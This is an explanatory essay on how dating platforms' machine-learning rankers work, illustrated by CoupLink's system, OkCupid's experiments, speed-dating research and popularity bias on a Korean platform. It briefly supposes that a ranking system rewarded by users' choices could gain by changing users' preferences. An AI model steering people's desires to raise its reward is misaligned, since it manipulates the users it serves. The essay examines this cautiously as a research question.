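# Algorithmic matchmaking as a case of AI changing human preferences and society

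## How dating platforms choose whom to show

Online dating platforms are websites and apps where people post profiles and look for partners. A large platform has far more members than anyone could look through, so software decides which profiles each member sees and in what order. Many platforms now rank profiles with machine learning models, which use members' past behavior to predict how they will respond to one another. These platforms record which profiles members like or skip and use those records in their next predictions.

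Matchmaking software, like other AI systems that learn from human choices, may change what people want as well as predict it. Dating is a good place to study this because platforms record users' choices, and surveys can count the resulting couples and marriages. The strong claim is that the software already changes both what people look for in a partner and how a society pairs off. Whether that is true depends largely on how the software works.

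American couples now meet online more often than in any other way, according to Sharabi, in *Finding Love on a First Data*. In July 2022, 30% of US adults and 52% of those who had never married had tried a dating site or app, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of never-married Americans have used an online dating site* (2023). In January 2026, the survey firm SSRS (2026) polled 2,012 US adults and found that 63% of LGBTQIA+ adults and 34% of everyone else had tried one. Only 10% of people under 30, 8% of those aged 30 to 49 and 2% of older adults were using one at the time. Tinder was the most widely used. In SSRS's *The Public and Online Dating 2026 Topline* (2026), 48% of people who had ever dated online had used it, compared with 27% for Bumble and 21% for Hinge.

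The dating-app business is shrinking. Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid, had 13.8 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). Bumble had 3.08 million, down 14%, according to StockStory's *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026). Worldwide industry revenue fell for the first time in 2025, and Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) describes companies turning to live events and AI matchmakers in response. The platforms also rank members who don't pay, so their systems cover many more people than these figures show. On Grindr, fewer than one in ten users pay.

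### From sign-up to match

Most dating companies keep their recommendation systems private. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a system in daily use at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users.

CoupLink starts with a pool of active members, those who have logged in during the past week. It considers only pairs who meet some basic conditions, such as living near enough to each other and being close enough in age.

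Filters then narrow the pool by removing everyone outside a chosen category, such as an age range or a race. On Hinge, members can mark preferences as dealbreakers, and the app shows two people to each other only if each satisfies the preferences the other has marked. A woman who rules out men over forty is therefore hidden from them too. A member who answers "prefer not to say" about having children is hidden from anyone who has made that answer a dealbreaker.

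For the pairs that remain, CoupLink predicts how likely each person is to log in, how likely the first is to like the second, and how likely the second is to like the first back. The models are gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They use what members entered at registration and logs of their activity since. CoupLink uses the predictions to make a new list for each member every day and shows the people on it one at a time.

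The member sends a like or skips. Either sex can go first on CoupLink, but in practice it is mostly men. If the other person returns the like, the two match and can write to each other. Sekiya and colleagues call this a "date", although the two have not yet met in person. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) describes how many platforms show members two groups of people when they open the app, those who have already liked them and a set of new recommendations.

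Platforms then use members' activity to update their models, which CoupLink does daily. Skips count as evidence, as likes do. Hinge warns members that if they skip someone too quickly, its system may treat that person and similar people as a poor fit. If a platform never shows two people to each other, it gets no evidence about whether they would have been a good match.

CoupLink's predictions are good, but their accuracy varies. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Sekiya and colleagues report 0.916 for whether the man logs in, 0.906 for whether he likes the woman, 0.863 for whether she logs in and 0.800 for whether she likes him back. Her reply, which has no equivalent in film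 recommendation, is the hardest to predict.

### Why a person is harder to recommend than a film

A dating platform has to estimate two people's preferences and combine them, because a match requires both to agree. Software that recommends films mainly has to predict whether the viewer will enjoy the film, since only the viewer has a preference and any number of people can watch the same film. Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, use that name for systems in which a recommendation succeeds only if both people accept it. Suggestions of whom to follow on a social network don't qualify, even though they recommend people, because only the follower has to accept. Two people who are happy with a dating platform's recommendation may both stop needing the service.

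The other difference is that members have limited attention, and nobody can read and respond to hundreds of likes. Gilbert (2022), in *Cupid's Code*, describes work by Ignacio Rios, Daniela Saban and Fanyin Zheng with a large US app that shows most of its members three profiles a day. Each additional match lowered a member's probability of liking the next profile by 8 to 15 percent. When the researchers changed how the app selected profiles to account for this effect, how often members logged in, and more personal detail about their preferences, the number of matches rose by at least 27 percent. A member who likes fewer people this week may be busy with last week's matches, so the drop is weak evidence that their taste has changed.

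### The chance of a match, worked through

CoupLink combines its predictions by multiplying them. Suppose that A has a 0.5 chance of logging in and, once there, a 0.2 chance of liking B. Suppose that B has a 0.6 chance of logging in and, on seeing A's like, a 0.1 chance of returning it. The chance that showing B to A ends in a match is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.006

or six in a thousand. Multiplication is in order because each like rate already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The formula does take the two logins to be independent of each other, which is an approximation. Twenty-five candidates with B's figures would bring A 0.15 matches a day on average, about one a week.

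Suppose there is a second candidate, C. A is only half as likely to like her as B, at 0.1, but she logs in with probability 0.8 and would like him back with probability 0.3. Her product is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.012, double B's. C therefore comes first if the platform ranks by the chance of a match, although B would come first if it ranked only by what A wants. A's own login rate doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies every candidate's product equally. The order depends on how likely A is to like each woman and on two rates of hers: how likely she is to log in and how likely she is to like him back.

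Sekiya and colleagues simulated these two rules on a market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with rates drawn from CoupLink's predictions for an ordinary day in November 2024 and 25 women on each man's list. When the simulated platform ranked women by the like rate alone, men sent an average of 4.18 likes a day and got 0.22 matches. When it ranked them by the full product, men sent 3.53 likes and got 0.35 matches, or 16% fewer likes and 62% more matches. The size of this difference is more informative than its direction, because the simulation assumed the predictions were true and counted matches with the same product that the second rule sorts by. More of the men's likes went unreturned when the platform considered only whom they were likely to like.

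The product also favours women who log in often and like back readily, so the same women rank high on list after list, and some get more interest than they can act on.

Kishimoto and colleagues write that recommendation systems for dating mostly aim to maximise the total number of matches, while the companies that run them often depend on subscriptions and need members to stay. In their data from a large dating platform, members with few matches were much likelier to leave within the next month, and the first few matches made the most difference. They therefore propose a ranking method that estimates how each member's probability of staying rises with the number of matches, then favours the candidate who would add most to the sum of the viewer's probability and their own. In their toy example, one candidate would benefit the viewer most and another would gain most from being shown, each with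 a combined gain of 50 percentage points. A third candidate ranks first, with a combined gain of 60. In tests on synthetic data and on data from a Japanese platform, the method retained more members than rankings that maximised matches or evened out how often each profile was shown.

The same incentive could also lead a company to hold back good candidates until members pay. Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder and chief executive at the time, denied doing this when Fortune (2024) asked whether the algorithm steered people toward paid accounts. He argued that people who go on more dates tell their friends, and that "overall user growth is the lifeblood of our company." That is a sensible reason for a growing company not to hold candidates back, but it is weaker evidence about a shrinking one. In either case, his denial is not a measurement of what the algorithm does.

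### From questionnaires to learned models

Computer matchmaking is older than the web. In 1965, Operation Match, the first such service in the United States, used an IBM 7090 to pair people by their answers to a questionnaire about social class, family income and attractiveness, among other things (Parsons 2021, *Making Your Match*). When Match.com opened in 1995, it worked more like newspaper personal ads, with members clicking through profiles until they found someone they liked.

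Questionnaires came back in the 2000s, partly to spare people that search. Sharabi describes the two best-known systems. Starting in 2000, eHarmony asked new members as many as 450 questions. Its psychologists used regression, drawing on research on 5,000 married couples, to match people on traits they believed would predict a satisfying marriage. OkCupid added a less prescriptive form of matching in 2004. Members gave their own answer to each question, the answer they wanted from a partner, and how much they cared. According to *Dating Apps Matching Algorithms*, a set of university slides, the possible weights for importance are 0, 1, 10, 50 and 250, where 0 means irrelevant and 250 means mandatory. A "somewhat important" question has a weight of 10, so one mandatory question counts as much as twenty-five of them.

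Matching by questionnaire relies on what people say they want, so it assumes that they know. Platforms can instead track what people do. Smartphones pushed companies in that direction, because someone who signs up on a phone in two minutes will not answer 450 questions. Companies turned to collaborative filtering, which recommends whatever people with similar records have liked. If most of the men who like Dana also like Ruth, a man who has just liked Dana will soon see Ruth, even if nobody knows what the two women have in common.

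For dating, the method needs a second half. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, worked one out on records from a major Chinese site: 200,000 members and about two million messages over two months. They call two men similar in their interests if they write to the same women, and measure this as the number of women both men wrote to, divided by the number that either wrote to. Two men who between them contacted three women, one of whom heard from both, score 1/3. A parallel measure treats two women as similarly attractive if the same men write to them. To score a man x against a woman y, the algorithm compares x with the people whom messages already link to y and takes the average similarity. It does the same from y's side, and then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores:

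score(x, y) = 2 / (1/s(x,y) + 1/s(y,x))

The harmonic mean is low when interest is lopsided. If the one-way scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.45 but the harmonic mean is only about 0.18, well below the 0.4 for a pair who each score 0.4. If either score is zero, so is the result. The researchers also tested versions that used profile details such as age, height and education against versions that used only the pattern of messages. The message-based versions were much better at finding pairs who had written and replied to each other.

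Tinder, which launched in 2012, for a time gave each member a single desirability score using the Elo system from chess. Beating a grandmaster raises a chess player's rating more than beating a beginner, and a like from a popular member likewise raised a Tinder score more than a like from an unpopular one. Hinge adopted the 1962 Gale-Shapley algorithm, in which one side proposes in order of preference and the other holds on to its best offer so far and rejects the rest, until no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have. The algorithm needs a preference list from every person, but no member of a dating app has ranked thousands of strangers, so the platform has to fill in the lists with predictions.

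### What companies say about their current systems

Tinder says that it has dropped Elo scores and that activity now matters most, so it favours people who use the app often and at the same time as each other. It also considers distance, the interests people list, and the likes and skips each member gives and receives. It compares photographs too, and shows people profiles whose pictures resemble those they have liked before.

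Tinder also says that its algorithm does not track social status, religion or ethnicity. Even if that is true, a system that matches people by how their photographs look could pick up ethnicity without anyone recording it. In an informal survey that Parsons ran among friends and their friends, one person complained that liking one Asian man had filled the feed with Asian men. This is a single anecdote about an app Parsons does not name, and people readily see patterns in a feed, but it matches what similarity matching would produce.

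Hinge says that in 2025 it introduced a deep-learning system, a large neural network, that predicts both whom a member might like and who is likely to like that member back. The system therefore uses some kind of reciprocal score. Any member can set certain preferences, including ethnicity and religion, but only subscribers can set preferences for height, family plans and politics. Hinge defends this split by arguing that if everyone could add unlimited dealbreakers, everyone's pool of potential matches would shrink. The most expensive subscription also includes a feature that shows a member's profile to others sooner, according to Fortune.

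Neither company discloses the weights in its ranking or any figure for the accuracy of its predictions. CoupLink has let researchers publish its system's structure and its models' accuracy, but it too keeps its list of inputs private. Outsiders can therefore describe the general type of system these platforms use with some confidence, but they can be much less sure how any one platform affects its members.

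### The claim in five premises

The claim that such machines change what people want and how a society pairs off is really several claims in a row:

1. Ranking changes whom people see and whom they match with.
2. Those changes carry through to lasting couples.
3. Experience on a platform changes what people want.
4. The changed choices train the next ranking.
5. A system that earns its reward from people's choices can gain by changing the people who make them.

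Each of these could be true without the next. Ranking could change many matches without changing the kinds of couples that form, if most matches don't lead to relationships and people settle with the sort of partner they would have found anyway. It could change couples without changing anyone's preferences, because a person with the same tastes but different options will often end up with a different partner. Preferences could also change without affecting the ranking, if people act on their new tastes in bars or after they have deleted the app.

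At least one platform, CoupLink, is documented to retrain its ranking on users' choices. It is unclear whether those choices change because people want different things or only because the previous ranking showed them different people. If the surest way to collect likes is to show people what they already want, this loop between choices and ranking could run for years without rewarding any change in taste.

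## What people say they want, whom they choose, and whom they like after meeting

There are at least three ways to find out what someone wants in a partner. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a profile, survey or filter setting. A revealed preference is what a person's choices imply they want, given the options the platform showed them. Liking after a meeting is how much someone wants to see a particular person again after spending time with them. Psychologists often call this a revealed preference too, because they infer which traits matter to people from how those people rate their dates. The distinction matters on platforms because they record huge numbers of likes but very few dates.

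Stated preferences, choices, and liking after meeting are all imperfect measures of desire. Social norms probably distort what people say more than what they do, since someone who wants a rich partner may not want to write it down. Forms also let people ask for everything at once, without trade-offs. *Dataclysm*, a 2014 book by OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder, describes members marking all kinds of answers as mandatory.

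Choices depend on what people expect as well as what they like. Suppose a man would rate a date with Ann 9 out of 10 and a date with Beth 6, but he thinks Ann has a 10% chance of writing back and Beth has a 30% chance. If he multiplies each rating by the chance of a reply, Ann scores 0.9 and Beth 1.8, so he writes to Beth. Anyone judging his taste by his messages would conclude that he prefers Beth. The effort of searching can also hide what he likes. If the woman he would like best is two hundredth on his list and he stops at thirty, his record contains nothing about her.

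Liking someone after meeting them is closer to what most people are looking for, but people may rate a date kindly out of politeness or coolly because they expect rejection. Someone worn out by months of searching may agree to a second date they would once have declined. People also rarely rate someone they chose not to meet, so their earlier choices largely determine which dates are available to learn from.

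### A user who ticks "no preference"

A man might tick "no preference" for race, like only the profiles of women from one racial group, and then enjoy a blind date with a woman from another group whose profile he would have skipped.

His answer on the form may be true, or it may be what he thinks a decent person should tick. It may also be an instruction to the software not to rule anyone out for him, whatever his own habits are.

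His likes are weak evidence of what he wants without a record of whom he skipped. Suppose the app has shown him 180 women from the group he likes and 20 from other groups, and he has liked 18 of the 180, or one in ten, and none of the 20. If he were equally interested in both sets, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times) of his skipping all 20. If he had skipped 200 women from other groups without liking any, that chance would be under one in a billion, and equal interest would no longer be a believable explanation. Even then, he could be skipping women who he assumes would reject him.

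The date shows that he liked a woman he would have missed by swiping, but it is weak evidence about everyone else.

A platform that relied on his form would show him women of every group. If it relied on his likes, it would show him women of only one group, and if it relied on the date, it would show him more women like the one he met, based on one evening. All three records could be accurate in the same week without any change in what he wants. A gap between what people say and what they do is therefore not evidence that a platform has changed their preferences. To show such a change, researchers would have to measure the same kind of preference twice.

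### Photographs, text and blind dates on OkCupid

Some of the best-known evidence on these gaps comes from OkCupid's internal experiments. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes a test of how much a profile's text matters. OkCupid took a small sample of profiles and hid the text half the time, so each profile received one score for the picture alone and another for the picture with the text. The text made up less than 10% of the score. The site had earlier let members rate looks and personality separately, and the two scores were within half a point of each other for 92% of the people sampled. One woman whose profile had no text was in the 99th percentile for personality.

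These are a company's figures, and Rudder does not give the sample size or explain how he arrived at the 10%. They also measure quick ratings, and a user might rate a profile on its photograph but still decide whether to write back based on its text.

On January 15, 2013, OkCupid removed every photograph from the site for seven hours, partly to promote a new blind-date app. Members sent 30,333 messages in those hours, and 8,912 eventually got replies. Rudder reported that this reply rate was about 40% higher than usual. Almost a quarter of the pairs who were talking exchanged contact details before the photographs came back, roughly twice the expected share. When the photographs returned at 4 p.m., 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations.

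According to figures in Rudder's book, conversations that were under way when the photographs returned went on for another 4.4 messages on average, about a fifth fewer than the expected 5.6. That is a smaller drop than he implied when he wrote that those conversations "melted away".

The higher reply rate is also hard to interpret because traffic fell by more than 80% that day, according to *How I’m Debunking a Myth About Online Dating* (Blumme, 2015), which summarizes an article by Rudder. The people who stayed had chosen to talk to strangers they couldn't see. With so few others online, they may also have had fewer messages and more time to answer them. OkCupid compared them with users on a normal Tuesday, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hiding photographs from the effect of losing most users.

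The blind-date app provides better evidence. Crazy Blind Date picked a time and place for two people, who saw only each other's first name and a scrambled thumbnail of their photograph and could not talk beforehand. About 10,000 people went on dates through the app before OkCupid closed it, and after each date they were asked how it had gone. Most also had OkCupid accounts, so Rudder could compare their answers with how attractive other members had found them. Women had a good time on 75% of dates and men on 85%, and the difference in looks between the two people had almost no effect.

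One objection is that people who agree to a blind date care less about looks than most. Rudder partly answers this by checking how the same women behaved on the main site, where they replied much more often to better-looking men, as other women did. But replies on the site and answers to the app's question measure different things. A woman can enjoy a date with a man she isn't attracted to, and the app's question doesn't distinguish enjoyment from attraction.

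### What speed-daters said and whom they liked

In speed-dating studies, researchers ask people directly about their attraction to those they meet. For *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2007) recruited 163 students at Northwestern University. One to two weeks before the event, the students rated how important it was that a partner be physically attractive, have good earning prospects and be personable (for example, friendly and trustworthy). Each student then had 9 to 13 four-minute dates. After each date, they rated the other person on the same traits and reported how much they wanted to see that person again. For the next month, they filled in a questionnaire every three days about their matches and anyone else who interested them.

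Before the dates, the men put more weight on looks than the women did, and the women put more on earning prospects, as in decades of earlier surveys. Both differences disappeared on the dates. The correlation between finding someone attractive and being interested in them was 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between earning prospects and interest was 0.19 for men and 0.16 for women.

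The researchers then tested whether each student's stated preferences predicted their own reactions. Every student had met about a dozen people, so the researchers could estimate how strongly a trait such as looks affected that student's interest and compare this with what the student had said. Of 72 such correlations, two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. With that many tests at the usual threshold, three or four would be significant by chance. The students' stated preferences were fairly consistent when they were asked again a month later, so they weren't answering at random.

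Fear of rejection is an unlikely explanation for this result, at least at an event where a private "yes" carries little risk. Such fear could have led students who prize beauty to hold back from the most beautiful people. To check, Eastwick and Finkel separated the dates on which students rated the other person above themselves from those on which they rated the other person below. In both groups, students liked people more the higher they rated them.

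These results also suggest that looks still matter once people meet. Attractiveness was the best predictor of interest at the tables, ahead of personality. Six outsiders' ratings of the students' photographs also predicted interest. A platform that sorts people by their pictures is therefore using information that matters in person, although whether people enjoy a blind date may not depend on looks.

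For income, stated preferences and online choices agree fairly well. Eastwick and Finkel report that the economists Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely studied messages between online daters and found that men's incomes predicted how many messages they received from the other sex, while women's incomes did not. Message counts are an imperfect measure of preference, since they also depend on how many people saw the profile. Still, the finding suggests that women who say they want a man with money also write to men who have it. At the speed dates, a partner's earning prospects increased women's interest no more than men's. This difference from the online results may be partly due to the samples, because the speed daters were students, who could only guess at one another's future pay.

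Eastwick's later work found the same kind of gap in larger groups. A meta-analysis described in UT Austin's *Review of Research Calls Into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013) found that looks matter more to men than to women when they judge profiles, but equally to both once they have met. Women generally say they prefer older partners. But in a study of more than 6,000 people whom the matchmaking company Tawkify sent on blind dates, women were as drawn to younger partners as men were, according to UC Davis' *Men and Women Equally Attracted to Younger Partners*. These daters were aged 22 to 85 and wanted long-term partners, so the gap isn't limited to students.

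### Whether anyone can predict who will click

Even if people can't say what they want, software might find patterns in their answers that they miss. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* on the same 163 students and 187 more from a second set of speed-dating events. Everyone had answered a questionnaire about their personality, values, relationship habits and ideal partner, which produced 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second.

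The researchers first split each person's rating of each date into parts:

desire = overall average + how keen this person is on everyone + how much everyone likes this date + what is left for this pair

Suppose the average rating is 5. Maya gives an average of 6, one point above that, and Tom receives an average of 4.5, half a point below. From those averages, we would expect Maya to give Tom 5.5. If she gives him 8, the remaining 2.5 points are specific to the pair. Matchmaking companies claim to find this pair-specific part, which was the largest, at about 35% of the variation in desire. The date's general popularity accounted for about 24% and the rater's general keenness for 13%, with the rest attributed to measurement error.

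They then used random forests, a method that combines thousands of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The method can detect combinations of traits that researchers didn't specify in advance, such as whether extraverts appeal mainly to people with low self-esteem. The models predicted 4 to 18% of the variation in how keen people were in general and 7 to 27% of the variation in how popular they were. They could not predict any of the variation specific to a pair.

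This is consistent with the accurate predictions of likes that CoupLink reports. A model given only how freely each man gives likes and how often each woman receives them could predict many likes correctly without any information about who suits whom. High accuracy on likes is therefore weak evidence that a platform can predict compatibility.

The result has limits. The students were about 19, the dates lasted four minutes, and each group had only about a thousand pairs. The models had questionnaire answers but no photographs or records of past choices. The models were also predicting one person's desire for another, which is easier to predict than mutual attraction and different from a happy marriage. The result is strongest as evidence against services that promise instant chemistry from a questionnaire.

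Rudder is more hopeful. He writes that in about three-quarters of the long-term couples OkCupid has brought together, both people gave the same answers about whether they like scary movies and whether they have travelled alone abroad. But he doesn't say how often two random members would agree. If most people answer yes to both questions, most couples will match on them even if the answers have nothing to do with love.

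### The case that stated ideals do predict something

Other researchers think the speed-dating studies were unlikely to find an effect, partly because the people taking part varied too little. If people want a partner to have some minimum level of status, that preference won't show up among university students who all meet it. Li, Yong and colleagues argued in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices* that such preferences do matter early on. They chose the speed-dating partners so that participants met some people who were low on a given trait and some who were in the middle. Under those conditions, participants' stated preferences for status and looks corresponded to whom they liked.

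In *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy*, Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024) point out another problem. If attraction depends on several unrelated traits, no single trait can account for much of it. With nine equally important traits, each would explain a ninth of the variation, and caring a little more than average about one of them would barely change the total. Small studies would usually miss such a small effect. In their own study of 1,145 Australian students on three-minute dates, stated importance corresponded to attraction for four of nine traits: kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity. However, the students stated their preferences after the dates, so the people they had just met may have influenced their answers.

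*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far, with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Researchers on different sides had been using different statistics, so the team committed in advance to running all the main ones. The most informative one compares a person's ideals on 35 traits with the traits they see in a particular partner, after subtracting the average for each trait. Because nearly everyone wants kindness, having a kind partner doesn't count as a special match, but wanting ambition more than most people do and having an unusually ambitious partner does.

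People tended to feel more positive about partners who more closely matched their own stated preferences. The effect was 0.19, or about 4% of the variation in those feelings, and it fell to 0.11 once the researchers accounted for how closely the partner matched what people in general want. For single traits, the average effect was 0.04. Both sexes also understated how much looks mattered to them, especially women. Women overstated how much earning potential mattered to them, while men understated it.

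Zhao and colleagues give reason to doubt even the larger figure. When they combined many traits into one score in their own data, every version of the score seemed to predict attraction. Further checks, including tests that shuffle the data to see what chance would produce, suggested these effects were statistical artefacts. They also describe an experiment by Sparks and colleagues in which 138 people went on hour-long blind dates and rated each other on the traits they valued most and on the traits another participant valued most. Ratings on people's own preferred traits predicted attraction no better than ratings on the other participant's.

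The evidence for stated ideals is stronger among established couples. *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?* found that people's partners were very close to what they said they wanted. But people lower their standards to fit the partner they have, and badly matched couples may break up before researchers can study them. Eastwick and colleagues partly answer the objection about lowered standards, because they found an effect of about the same size among people who had given their ideals before the relationship began. On balance, what people say they want probably does predict whom they like, but too weakly for a platform to pick out one stranger from a thousand.

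### What forms, swipes and interviews collect

Forms that collect stated preferences work well for things people know about themselves and a photograph can't show, such as whether they want children. They work less well for attraction, which people find hard to describe in advance. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a 2026 study of how Chinese students rank what they want in a partner, makes this point about its own results. Shared values and responsibility are familiar things to ask for, while attraction may depend on a particular person's voice or manner. Singapore's FirstDate, a pilot service for government workers, pairs people by their preferences and presents one match at a time, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026). Users don't have to swipe, but their matches still depend on what they can put into words.

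Swipes record revealed preferences, and a member can make a hundred swipes in an evening. They are therefore far more plentiful than reports of dates and more convenient for training a model. A model trained on swipes predicts how people respond to a photograph and a few lines of text when another profile is waiting. To learn whom people like after meeting, a platform has to ask them, as Crazy Blind Date did. The answers come slowly, and on most apps they would come only from pairs who had already chosen each other online.

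Some newer matchmaking services use conversational AI to interview people aloud. A San Francisco woman using one of them, Known, talked to an AI voice for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, her past relationships and whether she wanted something serious, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). Weeks later, the service sent her a match and a written summary of why the two might suit each other. The man was not her type, and she didn't want to pay the US$15 fee to meet him. Her experience shows that a match can seem suitable based on what someone says in an interview and still not appeal to them enough to meet, though one case can't show how often the service succeeds.

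An interview mostly produces stated preferences, in more detail than a form. The interviewer can follow up on vague answers, and a voice recording may contain information that a questionnaire leaves out, but whether this helps is unknown. The students in the study by Joel and colleagues also described their values, personalities and ideals at length, and none of it predicted who would particularly like whom. OkCupid found that telling people they were a good match made them act more like one. If Known's customers enjoy their dates, some of the success that the company credits to its choice of partner may therefore come from the written summary explaining the match.

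Justin McLeod, who left Hinge at the end of 2025, is building another such service, Overtone. Investors including Match Group have put $18 million into it. McLeod promises that it will have no "opaque, algorithmic feeds trained on split-second impulses", a phrase that fairly describes the weakness of swipe data. Overtone's press release calls the service "grounded in relationship science", but SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) reported that solid detail about it was scarce as of August 2026, before its launch. Grindr's Edge, which costs $120 a month, evaluates how compatible profiles are and recommends dates. Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, told Marketplace that it works almost like a concierge.

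These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and no one seems to have independently tested any of the products yet. A useful test would send some customers on dates with people the AI chose and others on dates with people picked at random from those who met the same basic requirements, without telling either group how their dates were chosen. It would then ask everyone whether they wanted to meet again.

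## How ranking changes who gets attention and matches

Nobody has yet run that test on an AI matchmaker, but researchers have run similar ones on ordinary ranking systems. They changed the order in which a dating platform showed people, either in one region or for randomly chosen members, and counted the likes, matches and messages that followed. These experiments are the best evidence on the first of the five premises, that ranking changes whom people see and whom they match with. Ranking changes whom people see almost by definition, since a member of an app that shows three profiles a day sees whichever three the app selects. It might not change whom they match with, because a platform could redirect thousands of likes to people who never return them, leaving matches almost unchanged.

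### Popular people, popularity bias and congestion

Popularity bias is the tendency of a ranking to show already popular people more often than others. Suppose a platform shows Nadia and Petra to 100 men each, and 30 like Nadia while 10 like Petra. The ranking did not cause this threefold difference, since both women were shown equally often. If the platform responds by showing Nadia to 300 men and Petra still to 100, and men keep liking them at the same rates, Nadia gets 90 likes and Petra gets 10, a ninefold difference.

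Congestion occurs when a person receives more interest than they can act on. If Nadia has time to answer ten people, 30 likes are too many, even if the ranking is unbiased. A biased ranking can also cause no congestion, as in a small town where it might bring the most popular member five likes, which she can easily handle.

Equal exposure would therefore end the bias without necessarily ending the congestion, because Nadia would still get three times as many likes as Petra.

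### Whom a Korean platform showed

Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, measured popularity bias on a major South Korean platform, using data on about 243,000 users and more than 30 million interactions over 15 months. A journal later published the study, joint work with Soo-Haeng Cho and Hyeunjung Hwang, as *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*.

Every day the platform sends each user two cards, each with one photograph and a few basic facts such as age and area. The user can open a card to see the full profile and can then send a message. If the other person accepts the message, the two match and can chat. Users also give each person the platform shows them a rating from 1 to 5. A person's attractiveness score is the average of the ratings they receive.

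In a regression on 238,796 users, each extra point of attractiveness was associated with 64% more recommendations, after controlling for sex, age, region, religion, smoking habits, time on the platform and whether users had verified their names. The increases compound, so someone with a score of 4 would be recommended about 2.7 times as often as a similar person with a score of 2.

The people who appeared most often were also the hardest to match with. Popular women (those with above-average scores) accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, while other women accepted 13%. The relative gap was smaller for men: popular men accepted 38.7% and other men 45.2%.

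This is a correlation, and the platform may not use attractiveness scores. The regression leaves out how often people logged in, for example, and attractive people may log in more because they have more messages waiting. If the platform favored frequent visitors, it would then show attractive people more often even without using the scores. This would still be popularity bias, but removing attractiveness scores from the algorithm wouldn't fix it.

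Sex affected how often the platform recommended someone much more than looks did. It recommended women about ten times as often as comparable men, because there were five men for every woman. Even a woman of average popularity could have faced congestion under almost any ranking.

### When revenue and matches conflict

The Korean platform charges users when they open cards and when they send messages, but not when they accept a message, so it earns money whether or not the interest is mutual. Çeldir and the other researchers modeled the platform and its users as players in a three-stage game to work out what such a company gains from popularity bias.

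In the game, half of the women are popular. The platform first chooses what share of the women it shows to men are popular. Each man then decides whether to pay to write to the women he has seen. He multiplies the value of a match by the chance that the woman will accept, and compares the result with the value of his other options plus the price of the message. Finally, the women decide which messages to accept. Popular women are choosier because they have better options elsewhere, and every woman becomes choosier as she receives more messages.

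Let *q* be the extra value of a match with a popular woman, and let α be how much choosier popular women are, with both between 0 and 1. Leaving aside congestion and the price of a message, a man's chance of writing to a popular woman is proportional to

(2q + 1)(1 − αq)

and his chance of writing to another woman is proportional to 1. The first bracket grows with a popular woman's appeal and the second shrinks with her choosiness. If q is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the product is 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56. Men write to popular women more, so a platform that wants to sell messages shows more of them. If α is 0.9, the product is 2.6 × 0.28, or about 0.73. Men have now given up on popular women, and the platform earns more by showing the others.

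The switch comes at α = 2/(2q + 1). If q is 1/2 or less, this threshold is at least 1, the maximum value of α, so the platform earns most by favoring popular women at any level of choosiness below the maximum. Congestion reduces the bias because men are less keen to write to a woman whom the platform is showing to everyone else.

A platform that wants to maximize matches has to account for two effects of women's choosiness: it discourages men from writing, and it leads women to refuse many of the men who do. The ranking that maximizes matches is therefore similar to the one that maximizes revenue when popular people are only a little choosier than others, but different when they are much choosier. In the Korean data, popular men were 19% choosier than other men, and popular women were 70% choosier than other women.

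Çeldir then simulated 15 months on the platform, using a machine learning model's predictions of who would open, send and accept. One version ranked people to maximize revenue, one ranked them to maximize matches, and one picked them at random.

| Whom the platform shows | Aim of the ranking | Popular people among those shown | Messages sent | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, to men | Revenue | 69% | 561,462 | 81,295 |
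| Women, to men | Matches | 52% | 453,686 | 111,845 |
| Women, to men | None (random) | 45% | 242,881 | 35,887 |
| Men, to women | Revenue | 68% | 99,870 | 44,793 |
| Men, to women | Matches | 66% | 97,799 | 45,443 |
| Men, to women | None (random) | 43% | 36,089 | 16,316 |

Aiming for revenue reduced matches by only about 1% from the maximum possible when the platform showed men to women, but by 27% when it showed women to men. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* concludes that revenue and matching are "not necessarily at odds", which fits the first result much better than the second.

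The paper also concludes that some bias against unpopular users can help both the company and its users, because random recommendations produced far fewer matches than either of the other rankings. This doesn't follow, because choosing at random discards the platform's predictions about who would like whom, as well as any preference for popular people. The simulation didn't include a platform that uses its predictions but shows everyone about equally often, which would settle the question. The table suggests that such a platform might do well. When the platform showed women to men, ranking for matches produced three times as many matches as random choice but raised the share of popular women only from 45% to 52%, so most of the gain probably came from better pairing.

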